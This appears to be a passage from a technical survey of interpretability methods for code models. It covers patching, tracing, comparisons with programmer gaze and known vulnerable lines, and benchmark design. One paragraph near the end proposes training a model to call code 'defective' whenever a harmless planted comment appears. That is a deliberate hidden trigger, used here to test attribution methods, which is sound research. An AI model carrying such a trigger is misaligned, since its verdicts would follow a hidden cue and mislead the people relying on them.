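Patching can only detect the influence of something that differs between the two programs. If they differ only in whether they use `>` or `>=`, the assignment to `limit` will seem unimportant, even though the verdict depends on it as much as on the operator. Testing the assignment requires another pair of programs in which the assignment differs. Changing `len(items)` to `len(items) - 1` in the second program would do this, but it adds tokens, so later positions no longer line up. Writing `len(items) - 0` in the first program is unnatural but keeps them aligned.

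Some researchers add random noise to the first layer's input instead of writing a second program. Yeo and colleagues found that noise made a model assign about equal probability to both answers, whereas replacing words made it switch to the other answer. Tests that use noise may therefore measure how well a patch restores the model's original preference. Abdelsalam and colleagues caution that results also depend on the size of the patched part and on how researchers measure the change.

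A patch that leaves the answer unchanged is hard to interpret. The relevant information may have been elsewhere, as *PatchLens* concludes, or it may have been in several places at once. Removing redundant cues one at a time can miss their effect for the same reason. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) argues that factual knowledge is redundant in this way. Patching several positions together can reveal the redundancy, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

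Campos and colleagues warn that a successful patch can also mislead, because it may work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They therefore compare copying their chosen part of the vector with copying random parts of the same size.

Tracing tools look for important components automatically, but their results are approximate. Circuit Tracer, which Al Atiiq and colleagues used, replaces parts of the model with simpler components trained to imitate them, and estimates contributions from gradients. With the study's settings, it ignored contributions below 0.01, though many small contributions could matter together. The paper's claim that detection uses only 16% of the model's capacity comes from a trace of a single function, in which 1,597 of 9,944 examined nodes were active.

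It is best to treat the findings of such a tool as hypotheses and test them directly. *CodeCircuit* (2026) describes a model that wrote a binary search with the faulty line `high = mid`. When the experimenters suppressed one feature that their trace had identified, the model wrote the correct line, `high = mid - 1`. This is good evidence that the feature influenced that line, although it is only one example.

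Patching also takes a lot of computation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, notes that each combination of layer and position requires another full run. For a 50-token prompt and a 32-layer model, that is 1,600 runs for one pair of programs, and patching each of 32 heads per layer separately would take 51,200. An edit to the source code takes one run, or a few dozen with repeated sampling. It therefore makes sense to find the influential program entities with edits first, then patch only at their positions and at the words of the explanation that mention them. Patching works only for models whose weights are available.

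## How links compare with human attention and known faulty lines

Edits and patching test a link by changing something and observing how the model responds. Another approach compares attribution scores with information from outside the model, such as what programmers consider important or which lines are faulty. Once the labels exist, such comparisons can cover thousands of programs with little effort.

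Agreement with programmers measures only plausibility, because a tool that imitated programmers and never used the model would do just as well. Known faulty lines can show whether the model used the right evidence for its verdict, provided the attribution method is sound. If a model flags `read_item` but the comparison gets a low score, the model may have relied on something else, or the method may have failed to detect its reliance on the comparison. The faulty-line labels are also uncertain because they often come from repairs. The label for `read_item`, for example, would depend on which of the two possible repairs the developer made.

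### What programmers consider important

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how models generate code from prose in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*. Two programmers marked the essential words in 1,138 descriptions of Python tasks, on average 7 of the roughly 30 words in each. Their independent labels agreed with a kappa of 0.73 on the larger of the two task collections. Six models then wrote code for the tasks, and the researchers scored the words of each description with twelve methods. They call all twelve "attention", though only six use attention weights.

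Four other methods use gradients, and the last two change the description. One of these, SHAP, estimates Shapley values by deleting words. The other uses BERT, an older language model, to replace one word at a time with a likely alternative, and measures how much the generated code changes. The table compares each method's five or ten top-scoring words with the programmers' choices, averaged over five models. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

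| Method | F1, top 5 | Alpha, top 5 | F1, top 10 | Alpha, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with BERT | 45.7% | 0.27 | 51.4% | 0.26 |
| SHAP | 30.6% | 0.11 | 41.5% | 0.18 |
| Gradients (four methods) | 37.5–38.3% | 0.20–0.22 | 46.0–47.9% | 0.28–0.31 |
| Attention weights (six methods) | 24.4–33.2% | 0.00–0.12 | 39.8–47.2% | 0.14–0.27 |

Picking five words at random would give an F1 of about 20% by a simple word count, so most of the methods did better than chance. The method that replaces words agreed best with the programmers, though when agreement was measured by alpha, this was true only for the top five words. SHAP also changes the input, but it did worse than the gradient methods. It used only 50 altered versions of each description, which may be too few for a reliable estimate.

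In a separate study, 22 students saw the ten top-scoring words for eight tasks and rated how well the words matched their own attention. On a seven-point scale, SHAP scored 5.13, a gradient method 4.59 and an attention method 3.62. All three methods were applied to the model CodeGen-2.7B. On that model, the gradient method had matched the programmers' labels better than SHAP (49.2% to 41.1%), so two measures of plausibility can rank the same methods differently.

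A model can write good code while relying on different words in the task description than programmers do. GPT-4 solved 67% of the tasks, but its agreement with programmers on the top five words, measured with the word-replacement method, had an alpha of only 0.04. CodeParrot, a small model, solved 3.58% of the tasks and had an alpha of 0.29. Part of this gap may be due to random variation in GPT-4's answers, which the method would count as an effect of the replaced word.

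Kou and colleagues also report that attention patterns can explain 57 of 211 faulty solutions, or 27%. In 25 of the 57, the model attended to the right word, but the code did not reflect its meaning. For example, the model attended to "bell" in a request for the nth Bell number but wrote code for factorials. In the other 32, or 15% of the faulty solutions, the model neglected an important word. Without the same analysis of correct solutions, it is unclear whether neglecting words led to the errors.

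### Where programmers look in code

In *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking data from 27 programmers who had summarised Java methods. For 68 of these methods, they compared how long and how often the programmers looked at each code token with the token's SHAP scores from six summarisation models, including GPT-4, StarCoder and Code Llama.

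The models' scores had no general relation to the programmers' gaze. For any pairing of a summariser with a gaze measure, the correlation was statistically significant in at most 22% of the methods. Chance alone would produce about 5%, but the significant correlations were inconsistent in direction, often around 0.5 or −0.5. Summaries were no better for methods where the model's scores agreed more with the programmers' gaze.

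The scores of any two models, by contrast, correlated significantly in 85% of the methods, so the scores contain a consistent pattern, although it may come from SHAP as much as from the models. There is no equally useful comparison between programmers. Gaze duration and gaze count agreed for every method, but both come from the same people, so they don't show how closely one programmer's gaze matches another's.

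Li and colleagues used SHAP to score every pair of code token and summary token, then added up these scores to get one score per code token. The pairwise scores may be the most useful data for studying links. Programmers could instead mark the code behind a single phrase, and researchers could compare those marks with the scores for that phrase. This would still measure plausibility, but for individual links rather than a whole summary.

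*Follow-up Attention* (Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues, 2022) found more agreement, but it was still weak. The researchers recorded 92 sessions in which 25 developers answered questions about code, such as whether two threads could block each other, and gave three models the same questions. When they ranked the code by the overall attention each model gave it, the correlation with the developers' viewing time was 0.22 for CodeGen, 0.20 for InCoder and 0.04 for GPT-J.

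They then asked where a developer looks next. Their measure, follow-up attention, compares two tokens across neighbouring layers of the model. If the tokens that attend to `limit` in one layer are similar to those that attend to `index` in the next, the measure connects `limit` to `index`. For CodeGen, these connections correlated at 0.49 with the order in which developers moved between lines. The three lines with the strongest connections overlapped by 47% with the developers' top three.

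Two developers' top three lines overlapped by only 42.3%, less than the model's lines overlapped with a developer's, but their correlation was higher than the model's, at 0.56. The model's greater overlap isn't very surprising, because a single developer's gaze includes many accidental movements. Follow-up attention also worked best with the early layers. Paltenghi and colleagues suggest that even the model's initial representation of each token might be enough. If so, the agreement may reflect similarities between pieces of code more than how the model arrived at its answer.

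### Why the human comparisons disagree

These studies differ in many ways that could affect their results. In code generation, people marked important words in a short description, many of which, such as "largest" or "sort", translate directly into code. In the other two studies, researchers inferred importance from gaze, but a programmer may look at a line for a long time because it is hard to read, and may understand an important `>` at a glance.

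The scores also measure different things. SHAP and word replacement estimate how the input affects the output. Follow-up attention, which had the highest correlation with gaze, instead relates parts of the input to each other, and nobody has tested whether its connections influenced the model's answers. The static and follow-up results for CodeGen come from the same model and the same developers, so the difference between them depends on the question and the measure. To separate the other causes, researchers would have to apply SHAP and follow-up attention to the same programs and compare both with the same people's gaze and labels. The models are also old, so the figures probably don't apply to current ones.

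### Scores for lines that are known to be faulty

Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, compared attribution scores with the faulty lines of C and C++ functions. They used three small models trained to detect vulnerabilities (CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5-Small) and three kinds of score:

- attention weights from the first or last layer;
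- relevance propagation, which starts from the output and passes shares of it back through the network, layer by layer;
- integrated gradients, which add up the gradients as the input changes gradually from a neutral baseline, such as padding, to the real code.

For token i, with baseline value x′ᵢ and real value xᵢ, the integrated gradient is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where f is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The researchers add up the token scores in each line and rescale the totals to lie between 0 and 1. They then calculate

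alignment = Σ min(r, g) / Σ max(r, g)

over all lines, where r is a line's score and g is 1 for a faulty line and 0 for any other.

This measure is strict. Suppose the five lines of `read_item` get scores of 0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 0 and 0.6, so the comparison in the third line ranks first. If the label marks the comparison as faulty, the alignment is 1.0/2.3, or 0.43, because the assignment in the second line and the final line rightly have substantial scores too. If the developer repaired the assignment instead, the same scores give an alignment of 0.5/2.8, or 0.18.

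The next table shows results on Big-Vul, a collection of real C and C++ functions, for models trained on either Big-Vul or the Devign dataset. F1 here measures how well the models tell vulnerable functions from harmless ones.

| Model and training data | F1 | Attention, first layer | Attention, last layer | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, Big-Vul | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
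| LineVul, Big-Vul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| CodeT5-Small, Big-Vul | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| CodeBERT, Devign | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| LineVul, Devign | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| CodeT5-Small, Devign | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |

Pintore and colleagues conclude that lines without the vulnerability mostly drive the predictions. That is plausible, but an alignment of around 0.1 may be what these methods produce whether or not the model detects the fault. About 5% of the test functions are vulnerable, so flagging every function would give an F1 of about 0.10. The models trained on Devign hardly beat that, yet they align with the faulty lines as well as the two models with an F1 above 0.9. A comparison with random scores, or with scores based only on line length, would help to settle the question.

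Some of the low values have other causes. A vulnerable function that the model misses counts as zero, which mixes failed detection with misplaced scores. This rule may partly explain why alignment was 0.011 or less for models trained on a third dataset, PrimeVul, but it can hardly explain the results of the two best detectors. The models also saw only the first 510 tokens of each function. This limit cut short 426 of 1,055 vulnerable functions and may have removed the faulty line from some of them.

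In one example, CodeBERT, trained on Devign, correctly flagged a function that copies a string with `strcpy` without checking its length. But the first-layer attention scores were high for other lines, including one that calls `memcpy`. In Devign, `memcpy` appears in 766 vulnerable functions and `strcpy` in 36, so the model may have learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability and used that instead of the fault. Supporting this explanation would also require knowing how often each call appears in harmless functions. A more direct test would be to replace each call separately and see which edit changes the prediction.

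### When the prompt contains examples

Prompts for larger models often include solved examples. The thesis *The Impact of Few-Shot Examples for LLM-based Code Vulnerability Detection* selected examples that resembled the code under test and gave them to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which improved detection for Python and JavaScript. The thesis then used integrated gradients to find the 50 highest-scoring tokens in each prompt. On average, fewer than 2% of these were vulnerable tokens, even when the model's verdict was right. Between 40% and 52% were in the examples.

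These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. If a prompt has 2,000 tokens and the faulty line has 20, then on average 1% of randomly chosen tokens would come from that line. If the examples make up half the prompt, half the chosen tokens would come from them. But the result does point to a gap in tools that score only the program under test. When examples influence the verdict, such a tool wrongly assigns their influence to parts of the program, and links to the program's lines cannot fully account for the verdict.

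### Finding faults from changes in attention

LOVA, a method by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *If LLMs Would Just Look*, trains on known faulty lines in order to find others. A journal published it in 2026 as *Attention Is All You Need for LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Localization*. It works in four steps:

1. Number the lines of the program and ask a language model to find the vulnerability.
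2. Repeat the request once for every line, each time telling the model to pay attention to that line.
3. Measure how each of these requests changes the attention from the prompt's last token to the highlighted line and to the instructions. LOVA adds up the weights from all heads but keeps the layers separate.
4. Pass the changes to a small neural network, which has learned from labelled programs to estimate whether a line is vulnerable.

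A function with 60 lines therefore needs 61 prompts. The table compares LOVA with direct answers from the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last two columns show how often the top-ranked line was vulnerable.

| Code | LOVA, F1 | Direct answer, F1 | LOVA, first line | Direct answer, first line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ functions (Big-Vul) | 19.5 | 13.1 | 24.5% | 20.6% |
| C files (CVEFixes) | 15.5 | 4.6 | 35.8% | 5.1% |
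| Solidity contracts (SmartFix) | 80.0 | 5.5 | 81.3% | 25.8% |

The gains are large for files and contracts but modest for single functions. On Big-Vul, 37.6% of the lines LOVA flagged were vulnerable, and it found 13.2% of all vulnerable lines. Every test program contained a vulnerability, so the tests did not measure whether LOVA can tell vulnerable programs from safe ones.

The comparison also favours LOVA because its neural network was trained on labelled examples, while the language model was only prompted. A classifier trained on the text of each line would be a fairer baseline. The results show that changes in attention contain information about where the fault is but, as with the classifiers trained on activations, they don't show that the model used this information to reach a verdict.

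In an exploratory test in the same paper, the researchers inserted a vulnerability at line 70 of a program, but the model flagged lines 18, 82 and 92 instead. Those three lines had received more attention than others, and line 70 had not. In this one case, the attention scores would have looked bad if judged against the known faulty line, although they may have reflected quite well what the model was doing.

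### Earlier evidence on faulty code

*Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues, 2023) had already found weak agreement with faulty code. It compared the important tokens of four small detectors with two kinds of code. The first was any statement that could cause a vulnerability, such as an array access or pointer operation. Most models had an overlap of less than 50% with these statements, although vulnerable Big-Vul functions contained 146 of them on average. The second was the path that a static analyser had reported as leading to the bug, where the median overlap was below 7%. Marking the risky statements in the input improved the F1 score in 11 of 16 settings, by up to 9.57 points.

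These researchers also put a single space between all code tokens, which rarely changes what a C program does. LineVul then reached an F1 of only 0.39 on Big-Vul, compared with 0.91 in the tests by Pintore and colleagues. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, but if spacing explains much of the gap, LineVul relied partly on spacing, which does not make a line faulty. Its low alignment with the faulty lines would then accurately reflect how it makes predictions, and better attribution methods would not raise it.

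### Tests where the right answer is known

To check an attribution method separately from the model, an experimenter needs cases where the source of the output is known in advance. The noise test for FeatureSHAP used code known to have no influence on the output. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) used questions about facts to build tests in which the influential text is known, described in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*.

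In one example, the experimenters ask the model where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, and it answers "Newport" from memory. They then add a false passage that places the club in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage. They can also add a second false passage that places the club in Calgary, so the answer shows which passage the model used. In other versions, an irrelevant passage mentions a city that could distract the model. The experimenters also swap the order of the passages.

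The framework checks the scores at two levels. A good method should rank the passage that the model used above the other one, and it should give the highest score to the answer word itself. For passages, the measure is a difference in average rank among the top-scoring tokens:

margin = average rank of the other passage − average rank of the passage used

If tokens from the Ankara passage have an average rank of 4 and those from the Calgary passage 9, the margin is 5 when the model answered "Ankara" and −5 when it answered "Calgary". The framework also measures how well the top scores alone predict which source the model used. It divides the information the scores give about the source by the uncertainty about the source before seeing them, I(Y; X) / H(Y). The result is 0 if the scores give no information about the source and 1 if they always identify it.

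Sun and colleagues used these tests to compare ablation, integrated gradients, ordinary attention weights and their own method, MechLight, on five language models and four datasets. MechLight derives its scores from findings about the attention heads that matter most for using context. It did best in every scenario, while integrated gradients and attention weights did poorly in most. Every method became less accurate as the context grew longer.

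All four methods also had a position bias when there were two passages. Ablation and integrated gradients favoured the later passage, which was closer to the question, whereas attention weights and MechLight favoured the earlier one. If the same happens with code, the final line of `read_item` could get a high ablation score partly because the question follows it. An experimenter can test for this by putting the question before the code, or by reordering the functions if the file has several.

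These results make the faulty-line comparisons harder to interpret. The thesis on prompt examples relied on integrated gradients, so its low figure for vulnerable tokens may reflect a weakness in the method as well as in the model. However, the framework has been tried only on facts in prose, where the model can copy its answer from the text. The word "defective" doesn't appear in `read_item`, and reaching that verdict involves comparing two lines. MechLight uses heads that help a model draw on context, so it may not work as well for such verdicts.

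### What a benchmark for links would need

None of these tests covers links between a phrase and a program entity. A benchmark for such links would need separate answers for which entity the phrase refers to, which entities influenced the wording, and which influenced the verdict.

To create a reference set of links, several programmers should independently link phrases to unmarked code. The format should let them link phrases to operators, single occurrences of a variable and supporting statements, and mark phrases that have no target. Some of the explanations should be false.

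For influence on the wording, the design with Ankara and Calgary would translate well to code:

```python
def add_item(items, item):
    # at most 40 items
    if len(items) >= 60:
        return False
    items.append(item)
    return True
```

If the model's explanation says that the function refuses new items "once the list holds 60", the number must have come from the comparison, while "40" would have come from the comment. Swapping the two numbers in the code should then change the number in the explanation. The benchmark should also include explanations that mention the number twice, to test how a method handles copying.

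Influence on the verdict is the hardest part to test because the answer "defective" doesn't show which part of the code led to it. One solution is to train a model to answer "defective" whenever a function contains a certain harmless comment, using training programs in which the comment and real faults occur independently. The experimenter would test the model on all four combinations of comment and fault, and keep it only if its verdict always follows the comment. A sound method should then link the verdict to the comment, even when the explanation blames a faulty comparison and the comparison really is faulty. A method that passes this test might still fail on ordinary verdicts, which probably depend on less obvious cues.

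Other programs should contain two cues that can replace each other, or two that work only together. Programs of different lengths, with the decisive code in different places, would show whether the weaknesses found in prose also affect code. Each method should have to beat picking a line at random, picking the longest line, picking the line nearest the question, and simple name matching. Methods that learn from examples, such as AT2 and LOVA, would need separate training programs that share no planted cues with the test.
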